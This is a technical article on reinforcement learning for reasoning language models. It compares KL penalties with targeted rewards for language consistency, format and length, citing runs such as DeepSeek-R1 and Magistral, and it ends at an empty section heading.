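# Rewards for language consistency, format and length in place of a KL penalty

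## The KL penalty and why some training runs drop it

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train a language model further once it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers who train on human feedback usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's outputs become statistically different from those of a frozen earlier copy. Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have weakened or removed this penalty. Many of them also reward narrower behaviors, such as keeping to one language, following a template, or stopping before a length limit. How well these rewards can replace the penalty depends on what the penalty did in training.

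### How a reasoning model learns from rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and generates an output by sampling one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, and is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from the start of training.

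In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward. Training with such rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a setup in which a checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and a compiler runs submitted code against test cases. The checker does not assess the chain of thought, so a clear derivation and a garbled one receive the same reward if they end in the same number.

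Most of the training runs discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer is compared with what one would expect. GRPO does without that network. For each question it samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and compares each with the rest:

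$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the *advantage*. The optimizer raises the probability of an output's tokens when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Suppose a group of eight answers has two right ones with a reward of 1 and six wrong ones with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

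Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the effect of small added rewards. Suppose four answers are all correct and earn 1 point each, and three of them earn an extra 0.1 for staying in one language. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0, which give advantages of +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the fourth. The advantages would be the same if the only difference were that the fourth answer was wrong, so a 0.1-point difference can push the model as hard as a 1-point difference when nothing else distinguishes the answers. Some later variants change this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the division because dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. *Magistral* (Mistral, 2025) subtracts the group's mean but divides by a standard deviation taken over a larger batch, which keeps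 small differences small.

### What the penalty measures

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree everywhere. Suppose that at some point in an English solution, the reference model gives 99 percent of its probability to English words and 1 percent to Chinese ones, while the policy splits evenly between them. If each language counts as a single outcome, the divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.01)$, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. If instead the reference model splits evenly and the policy always writes English, the divergence is only $\log 2$, about 0.69. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty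 measured in this direction, from policy to reference, is largest for a policy that often does what the reference model almost never did. It is smaller for a policy that only stops doing one of several things the reference model often did.

The penalised objective, in the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

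for prompts $x$ and outputs $y$. The policy that maximises it is the reference model with probability shifted toward high-reward outputs, and the weight $\beta$ governs how strong the shift can be. Nobody computes the sum over all possible outputs. Training code estimates it from the sampled tokens, by taking the difference between the log-probability the policy gave each token and the log-probability the reference model gives it. That is why the penalty costs something to run: the reference model has to stay in memory and process every sampled output.

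In PPO the penalty usually goes into the reward, token by token. GRPO puts it directly into the loss, beside the reward term. DeepSeek's researchers note in *DeepSeek-R1* that the older placement penalises the accumulated divergence of a whole response, so that it may work as a hidden charge on length and keep chains of thought from growing. Their own objective for a question $q$ with sampled outputs $o_i$ is

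$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big( \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but they compare it with different models. The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the policy with itself just before the current round of updates, and clipping removes the incentive to move further than $\varepsilon$ allows in that round. Only the KL penalty, the term with $\beta$, compares the policy with the reference model, so clipping alone still lets the policy move arbitrarily far from that model over thousands of rounds. Runs that drop the KL penalty generally keep the clipping.

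### Its earlier use with human feedback

The KL penalty predates reasoning models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare texts, trained a *reward model* to predict the comparisons, and then trained GPT-2 to score well with that reward model. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In their style tasks, the raters judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move further from its starting point, it earned more reward but wrote less natural text. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a target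 divergence.

OpenAI's later work kept the KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) repeats the earlier reasons, that the penalty keeps outputs varied and close to familiar text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, uses the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, where the policy finds outputs that the reward model scores too highly. According to Lambert, unrestrained optimization can lead to repeated text, stray special characters, plausible mathematics with badly wrong answers, and switching between languages.

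Some of these purposes concern errors in the reward, and the rest concern what the reward does not measure, such as fluency, the choice of language and habits from earlier training. A checker that compares final answers largely prevents reward errors but does not address the qualities that the reward leaves out.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not been fine-tuned on example conversations. It used two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Neither reward covered readability or language consistency, and the model's chains of thought were hard to read, with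 some mixing English and Chinese in a single response. DeepSeek's researchers suspect that the mixing came from the pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages.

R1-Zero had a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* gives its weight as 0.001, a fortieth of the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the run. The stated reason is that a policy can end up far from its starting model after thousands of steps, and DeepSeek wanted to leave it room to explore while keeping training stable.

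If the policy switches language slightly more often by step 400, the new reference model does too, and the penalty no longer counts that change as divergence. With the reference replaced this way, the penalty limits how quickly the policy changes but does little to limit how far it eventually drifts. The first reference was also a base model, which had few conversational habits for a penalty to preserve. In R1-Zero, a light penalty with a moving reference did not prevent language mixing, so the run does not show that mixing comes from leaving the penalty out.

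### Published reasons for removing it

Three of the best-known removals date from March 2025, and the reasons behind them differ more than the shared conclusion suggests.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary when training a model to reason. Training on human feedback aims to adjust a model's behavior without taking it far from where it began, but a model that learns long chains of thought can move a long way from its starting distribution. This argument is weak on its own, because the movement justifies dropping the penalty only if it is mostly useful, and some of it may be a drift into mixed languages. The paper also doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty. Its table of gains runs from 30 percent on AIME 2024 with ordinary GRPO to 50 percent with all of the paper's changes, and has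 no row for removing the KL term.

Mistral gives a different reason in *Magistral*, which is that the penalty fails to restrain the policy. Mistral's researchers write that in GRPO the policy "diverges substantially regardless", and they find the compute for a second copy of the model unjustified. DeepSeek had seen much the same divergence over long runs, but responded by updating the reference model instead of removing the penalty.

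Liu and colleagues argue that the need for a KL penalty depends on where the reward comes from. A reward model learns from samples of an earlier policy and becomes unreliable on text unlike those samples, so it makes sense to keep the new policy close to the earlier one. A rule that checks answers doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away. Dropping the KL term also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs, and perhaps improves performance. This argument seems right for correctness, but it addresses only errors in the reward. A rule-based checker is just as accurate on a solution that is half in Chinese as on one wholly in English, so it gives the model no reason to avoid mixing languages.

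*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence for dropping the penalty. It used PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a KL term in the loss, with one in the reward, and with neither. The version with neither trained most stably and had the best average score across MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions). Both forms of the penalty slowed training and used compute, and dropping them left fewer settings to tune. A separate comparison on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model also favored training without a KL loss.

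This is the best of the published evidence, but it is slightly at odds with Mistral's claim, because if the penalty slowed learning in these runs, it was restraining something. Both observations could hold if the penalty weights differed, or if the penalty hampered useful changes while letting the overall distribution drift. The benchmarks can't settle the question because all three grade final answers, so a penalty that kept the reasoning readable but somewhat reduced accuracy would have looked purely harmful.

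Practice has varied since then. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes KL terms in the algorithm REINFORCE++ and in the Kimi team's method. Lambert reports that most implementations of training from human feedback still used the penalty in 2026, but many reasoning runs had dropped it as the runs grew longer and their rewards became harder to exploit.

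Some developers now omit the KL penalty even when the reward is not a simple rule. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) used GRPO without the penalty to train a model that checks mathematical proofs. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, provided the reward by grading each output on a four-step scale. The argument for dropping the penalty with rule-based checkers does not cover this case, because a language model judge can make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit.

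### Replacement or addition

Here, a *targeted reward* is a reward or penalty that depends on one measurable property of an output, such as its language, template or length. Some recipes use targeted rewards in place of the KL penalty, but the most famous one, DeepSeek's recipe for R1, used both. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a language-consistency reward based on the share of words in the target language. In the same stage, it kept the KL weight at 0.001 and continued to replace the reference model every 400 steps.

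DeepSeek combined the language consistency reward with other measures against language mixing. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples, and had another model translate their reasoning into the language of the question. Later it filtered mixed-language chains of thought out of the data for a further round of fine-tuning. The finished model's readability is therefore weak evidence of the reward's own effect.

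Other developers removed the KL penalty and put little or nothing in its place. Hu and colleagues used no format reward, because their prompt and the correctness reward were enough to teach the model the template. DAPO's designers added a length penalty to make training on overlong answers less noisy.

| Training run | KL penalty | Targeted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | weight 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | format |
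| DeepSeek-R1 | weight 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | format, language |
| DAPO | none | length |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | none | none |
| Magistral | none | format, language, length |

Magistral is a clear example of replacing the KL penalty with other rewards. In preliminary experiments without language constraints, Mistral's researchers often saw outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The outputs were coherent, but the researchers thought users would not want them. For the final recipe, they scored each output on format, correctness, length and language, with 0.1 for consistent language on top of a maximum of 1.0 for a correct, well-formatted answer. No term in that objective refers to the starting model, so no penalty protected any other habits the model kept from earlier training.

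## What a reward on one property fixes and what it leaves free

Mistral trained Magistral with a language bonus and no KL penalty, while DeepSeek trained R1 with both. One way to compare these choices is to work out which policy would score highest under each objective if training ran to completion. Real training stops before that point, but the calculation shows which changes to the policy lower the score under each objective and which don't.

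### The best policy with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, turns it into one:

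$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only best policy. Lambert works through the same steps. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives another reason for this uniqueness: for any positive $\beta$, the objective is strictly concave, so it has a single peak.

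Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the reference model updated on that evidence. The ratio between two outputs shows how the update works:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

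If two outputs earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as under the reference model. If one earns 0.1 more, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 1.5 at a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.25$, and by a factor of $e^{100}$ at the 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in KL-penalised training in general, every output the reference model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. Training with a KL penalty can therefore make an unwanted language rare but can't exclude it.

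### The best policies without one

With $\beta = 0$, the objective is the policy's average reward. This average is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, no matter how it divides the probability among them. Korbak and colleagues point out that if only one output has the highest reward, the optimal policy is deterministic, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want.

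When an automatic checker grades mathematics, all correct solutions get the same reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes format bonuses and length penalties as tie-breakers, because a small added reward makes well-formatted or concise solutions score higher than other correct ones. But the added reward separates only outputs that differ in the rewarded property, so two correct solutions of equal length, in the same language and template, still tie.

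A very small $\beta$ has a different effect from a $\beta$ of zero. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a right-or-wrong reward, as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative odds of its correct ones unchanged. At exactly zero, nothing in the objective favors those odds over any others.

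A policy can keep the reference model's odds and still produce little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the best policy tends to concentrate on few kinds of output. If the reference model gives one type of correct solution a much higher probability than the others, so does the KL-penalised optimum. This is a drawback for someone who wants many different proofs, but it helps if the more probable type is readable and the alternative is not.

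### Splitting the divergence in two

A targeted reward depends on an output $y$ only through some measured property $c(y)$, such as its language. Suppose we sort all possible outputs into groups by that property. The policy then has a probability $\pi(c)$ of producing something from group $c$, and a distribution $\pi(y \mid c)$ over the outputs inside the group. An output's probability is the product of the two. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the KL divergence also splits into a sum, a result known as the chain rule:

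$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{\text{KL}(\pi_c \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref},c})}_{\text{property term}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \pi(c)\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)}_{\text{within-group term}}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the policy's distribution over groups. When the property is language, the property term measures how much the mix of languages has changed. The within-group term measures how much the policy has changed among outputs in the same language, averaged over languages, so it covers fluency, tone, the steps of the argument and everything else besides language.

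The average targeted reward is $\sum_c \pi(c)\, r(c)$, which depends only on the mix, meaning the total probability the policy gives each group. The policy can redistribute probability within a group without changing this average. The KL penalty has one term for changes in the mix and another for changes within groups, and it weights them equally.

Adding more targeted rewards makes the groups smaller but doesn't change the argument. In Magistral's case, $c$ would be the combination of format, correctness, length and language. The objective doesn't favor either of two outputs that score the same on all four.

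### An example with four outputs

Suppose a user asks a mathematics question in Korean, and the reference model can produce four outputs. Output A is a readable, correct solution in Korean, with probability 0.10. Output B is also correct and in Korean but garbled, with probability 0.001. Output C is a correct solution in English, with probability 0.20, and output D is a wrong solution in Korean, with probability 0.699. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. The language bonus, if used, adds 0.1 for any output in Korean, even a wrong one.

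| | Reference model | KL penalty only ($\beta = 0.25$) | Language bonus only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Korean, readable, correct | 10% | 32% | any share | 40% |
| B: Korean, garbled, correct | 0.1% | 0.3% | the rest | 0.4% |
| C: English, correct | 20% | 64% | 0% | 54% |
| D: Korean, wrong | 69.9% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| All Korean outputs | 80% | 36% | 100% | 46% |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 1.0 | 2.3 to 6.9 | 1.0 |

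(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

With only the KL penalty, the reference probabilities of the three correct outputs are multiplied by $e^{1/0.25} = e^4$, or about 54.6, and that of D is multiplied by 1. The products are 5.46, 0.055, 10.92 and 0.70, and dividing each by their sum gives the percentages in the table. Correct answers rise from 30 to 96 percent. The share of Korean falls from 80 to 36 percent, although the penalty is fairly strong and nothing in the reward favors English. Most of the reference model's outputs are in Korean, but about two thirds of its correct ones are in English, so a policy that moves toward correct answers also moves toward English.

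The KL penalty discourages the model from switching languages, but the reward gained from more correct answers outweighs the penalty. Keeping the model close to the reference model therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays in the intended language when it solves problems better in another one.

With only the language bonus, A and B earn 1.1, C earns 1.0 and D earns 0.1. The best policies never produce C or D, and they can mix A and B in any proportion. If outputs are grouped by both correctness and language, these policies put all their probability on the correct Korean group. That group had a reference probability of 0.101, so the property term is fixed at $\log(1/0.101)$, or 2.3 nats. The within-group term is zero if A stays a hundred times as likely as B, and 4.6 nats if the policy always writes B. The total can therefore be anywhere from 2.3 to 6.9 nats, and all these policies earn the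 same reward. **The bonus does not protect readability**, because a policy that always writes garbled Korean scores as well as one that always writes clear Korean.

When both are used, the KL penalty keeps A a hundred times as likely as B, but the bonus raises the share of Korean only from 36 to 46 percent, because 0.1 is small next to a $\beta$ of 0.25. Raising the share to 90 percent would take a bonus of about 0.69, and wrong answers would then rise to 10 percent, because the bonus applies to D too.

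Lowering $\beta$ works better in this example. At $\beta = 0.025$, the original 0.1 bonus gives about 97 percent Korean, almost no wrong answers, and about 1 percent garbled text. This is the theoretical case for using a targeted reward to set the language and a weak KL penalty to control the properties that the reward leaves free.

But at low $\beta$ this protection depends on A and B earning almost exactly the same reward. Suppose B earned 0.005 more than A, perhaps because garbled text is shorter and a length penalty favors it. B's odds relative to A would rise by 2 percent at $\beta = 0.25$ and by 22 percent at $\beta = 0.025$. At $\beta = 0.001$ they would be multiplied by about 148, and the best policy would write more garbled solutions than readable ones. So a very weak penalty can settle exact ties, but even a slight difference in reward can override it.

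### The closest policy with a given property

The results for the combined case are an instance of something more general. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start with the outcome they want instead of choosing a bonus. They fix the average value that some property should have over all outputs, for example that half of a model's biographies should be about women. They then look for the distribution that has this average and otherwise has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Except in some limiting cases, the answer is

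$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda c(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number produces the desired average. If the requirement is that every output must have the property, the solution is again a filter on the reference model's outputs.

This has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum. A bonus of $b$ for a property, combined with a KL weight of $\beta$, corresponds to $\lambda = b/\beta$. Policies with the same average of $c$ receive the same total bonus, so only the KL penalty distinguishes them, and the one closest to the reference model scores highest. In the example, no policy that is right 95 percent of the time and writes Korean 46 percent of the time is closer to the reference model than the one in the last column.

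Khalifa and colleagues also use a "Pythagorean identity", which holds for any policy $\pi$ that meets the requirement:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the change needed to meet the requirement, and $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ is any change beyond that. If every answer must be correct and in Korean, the necessary change is 2.3 nats and the avoidable change ranges from 0 to 4.6 nats, the same split that the chain rule gave.

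A developer who sets a bonus instead of an average doesn't know in advance what share of outputs will be in the target language. The share depends on $b/\beta$, on how often the reference model used that language, and on how often it was right when it did. Khalifa and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from samples of the original model, so they don't have to guess it, but training toward the resulting distribution is still hard. At first, about 7 percent of the biographies written by their model, a version of GPT-2, were about women. They aimed for 50 percent and reached about 36.

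They also directly tested what happens when a reward covers only one property. The 17 tasks included using a particular word, using vocabulary from a topic, and satisfying a classifier for "very positive" text. With the property as the only reward, GPT-2 quickly learned to satisfy it but moved very far from its starting distribution, and its outputs became repetitive. One "very positive" sample reads "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance".

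This is evidence that the within-group term can grow large when nothing restrains it, but the conditions were harsher than in most reasoning runs. The runs did not reward correctness, which requires some coherence, and some of the rewarded properties were very rare. The word "Wikileaks" appeared in about 8 of every 100,000 of GPT-2's outputs, so including it every time requires a divergence of at least $\log(1/0.00008)$, or 9.4 nats. A model that already writes 80 percent of its outputs in Korean needs only $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats, to write all of them in Korean, if correctness plays no part.

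Khalifa and colleagues also tested the KL-penalised method that Ziegler and colleagues had used with human feedback. It kept the text fluent, but in the "very positive" task two sentences made up about 80 percent of 10,000 samples. One of them was "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The reward in these tasks was either 0 or 1, so the optimum would have kept GPT-2's relative probabilities among positive texts, and GPT-2 is very unlikely to have favoured two sentences that heavily. Training therefore probably failed to reach the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from choosing a good one and failing to approximate it.

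### Why real training ends somewhere else

The optimum describes where training would end, but training starts from the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps. The policy a run without a KL penalty produces therefore depends on the path training takes, and isn't a random member of the set of best policies.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this path in a simplified model where each output $i$ has its own adjustable score. If $p_i$ is the output's current probability and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then under unpenalised training

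$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

When two outputs have equal, above-average rewards, training raises the probability of the more likely one by more. In the four-output example with only the language bonus, readable A therefore increases its lead over garbled B, although their rewards are the same. The reward does not ensure this result, because training would have favored B instead if the reference model had made B more likely than A.

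The same formula works against the language bonus early in training. At the start, the average reward in the example is 0.38, so A has an advantage of 0.72 and English C has one of 0.62. But C is twice as likely as A, and its product $p_i a_i$ is 0.12, against 0.07 for A. The English solution therefore becomes more likely relative to the readable Korean one at first, even though the Korean one has the higher reward. This reverses only later, when wrong answers have become rare and C's reward is no longer above average. A run that stopped before then could end with less Korean than it began with, despite the bonus. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this later phase faster.

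In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a more reassuring result. With a right-or-wrong reward and under certain regularity conditions, unpenalised policy-gradient training converges to whichever optimal policy is closest in KL to its starting point. That policy would keep A exactly a hundred times as likely as B. The two results differ because Sinha and colleagues follow the gradient on each output's score, while Shenfeld and colleagues treat training as a series of projections onto nearby distributions. Neither idealisation exactly describes a large network trained with GRPO, but in both, the starting probabilities determine how the model divides probability among equally rewarded outputs. A model therefore seems unlikely to drift into garbled text only because the reward permits it. There would have to be another cause, such as a slight reward advantage, chance in the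 sampling, or habits that carry over from other prompts.

Chance matters because training works on samples. In Sinha and colleagues' simple grid task with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO ended up concentrated on one of them, even with an added incentive for exploration. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) also note, in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, that training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. With a probability of 0.001, B would appear in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight. Until it appears, a sampled KL penalty doesn't penalize it either.

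The outputs also share one set of weights, which the formulas don't account for, so rewarding Korean over English on one prompt may change tone, vocabulary or reasoning on others. A targeted reward leaves these properties free only in the sense that it doesn't score them.

Two features of actual recipes change the formula for $\pi^*$. GRPO divides the reward in the exponent by the group's standard deviation, so the same $\beta$ can act as a stronger or weaker penalty on different questions. Replacing the reference model during training can also weaken the penalty. If training reached its optimum before each replacement, the exponents would add up, and after $k$ rounds the policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. R1-Zero's 26 stretches of 400 steps at $\beta = 0.001$ would then be equivalent to a single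 run at about 0.00004. Its training surely didn't reach the optimum in each stretch, so this is only an upper limit on the weakening.

Stopping training early can partly replace a KL penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their Bayesian account, which describes the end point of training. It doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments with human feedback, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

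## How language-consistency rewards are built

A language-consistency reward depends on a program that can identify a text's language quickly enough to run on every output the model samples. Some developers count words, and others run a classifier over whole passages. The designs also differ in whether a wrong answer can earn the reward, which matters a lot when a model is weak in the target language.

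### Counting words

DeepSeek's reward for R1 is the target-language share of the chain of thought:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers added this number directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning problems and general prompts. It covers only the chain of thought, not the final answer. It doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong solution to a Chinese question gets the full amount if the reasoning is all in Chinese.

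*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) compares a version of this reward with a simpler one. Let $r_{\text{corr}}$ be the reward for a correct answer, $s(y)$ the target-language share of output $y$, and $n(y)$ its number of words outside formulas. The two rewards are

$$r_{\text{proportion}} = r_{\text{corr}} + 0.5\, s(y)$$

$$r_{\text{threshold}} = r_{\text{corr}} + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,s(y) \ge 0.5 \text{ and } n(y) > 10\,]$$

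where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without the minimum length, a model could collect the bonus for a few words in the right language.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on grade-school arithmetic problems translated into Ukrainian. With a reward for correctness alone, the Ukrainian share of its output ended at 0.3 percent. The share ended at 81.6 percent with the proportion reward and 85.0 percent with the threshold reward, with some loss of accuracy. The threshold reward's result is a little surprising, since it gives nothing extra for going beyond one half. Most outputs were probably mainly in one language, so a threshold of one half favored outputs almost entirely in Ukrainian. The researchers got a similar share, 88.0 percent, without a language reward by discarding any output that was at least half English and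 sampling again.

### Classifying whole passages

*Magistral* describes Mistral's procedure, which first removes code blocks and LaTeX (the markup for formulas) from the problem, the chain of thought and the answer. A fastText classifier, a small program that guesses the language of a text, then labels each of the three. If the labels agree, the output gets a reward of 0.1. The rule has no fixed target language, so on an English problem it rewards English. To train the model in other languages, Mistral's researchers translated 10 percent of their English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. The system prompt also included an instruction to write in the language of the task, so the reward was not the only influence. The researchers report that the trained model followed the user's language closely, with little mixing.

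Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, use a penalty instead of a bonus to train their M-Thinker models. They run langdetect, an open-source language detector, on the reasoning and on the answer. An output passes if langdetect finds only one language in each part, and it is the language of the question. The full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the language or the format is wrong} \\ R_{\text{acc}}\,(1 + R_{\text{align}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

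$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For $R_{\text{align}}$, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compares the new reasoning with a correct English solution that the model being trained wrote earlier. $R_{\text{align}}$ is the fraction of the English solution's intermediate results that also appear in the new reasoning.

The important feature is that a correct answer in the wrong language scores −1, lower than a wrong answer in the right language, which scores 0. Using a penalty rather than a bonus makes no difference in itself, because subtracting the group's mean cancels any constant added to every reward.

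The LANG method, from *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a reward of 1 if the language, format and answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. *R3S* (2026) describes nearly the same rule, but gives 0.1 for a wrong answer if the language and format are right and the text is not repetitive. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) give no reward for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1, plus 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for reasoning in the right language. They report that this avoided the collapse and the overfitting to the format reward that they had seen in early runs on low-resource languages.

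### One trace under eight rules

Suppose a user asks a question in Korean and the model writes a five-line chain of thought. Three lines have four Korean words each, one is the English "so the total must be three times that", and the last is only a formula. The final answer is correct, well formatted and in Korean. Excluding the formula, 12 of the 20 words in the chain of thought are Korean, a share of 0.6.

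The table compares this mixed trace with outputs that stay in one language. When a classifier determines the score, the mixed trace has two possible scores, because the classifier could pass or fail a text that is 60 percent Korean.

| Design | All Korean, correct | Mixed, correct | All English, correct | All Korean, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportion reward, weight 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
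| Threshold reward, weight 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Magistral | 1.1 | 1.1 or 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Bonus on correct answers only | 2 | 2 or 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| M-Thinker | 1 | 1 or −1 | −1 | 0 |
| LANG | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3S | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

(The DeepSeek-R1 row assumes that a correct answer is worth 1 and leaves out the format reward. The M-Thinker row sets the alignment score to 0.)

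Translating the English line would raise the two rewards proportional to the share, but not the threshold reward, because the trace already has the full bonus. The last two columns show how heavily each design weights language relative to correctness. Magistral's rule scores a correct English answer far above a wrong Korean one, DeepSeek's scores them equally, and the M-Thinker and R3S rules score the wrong Korean answer higher.

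### Formulas, borrowed words and shared scripts

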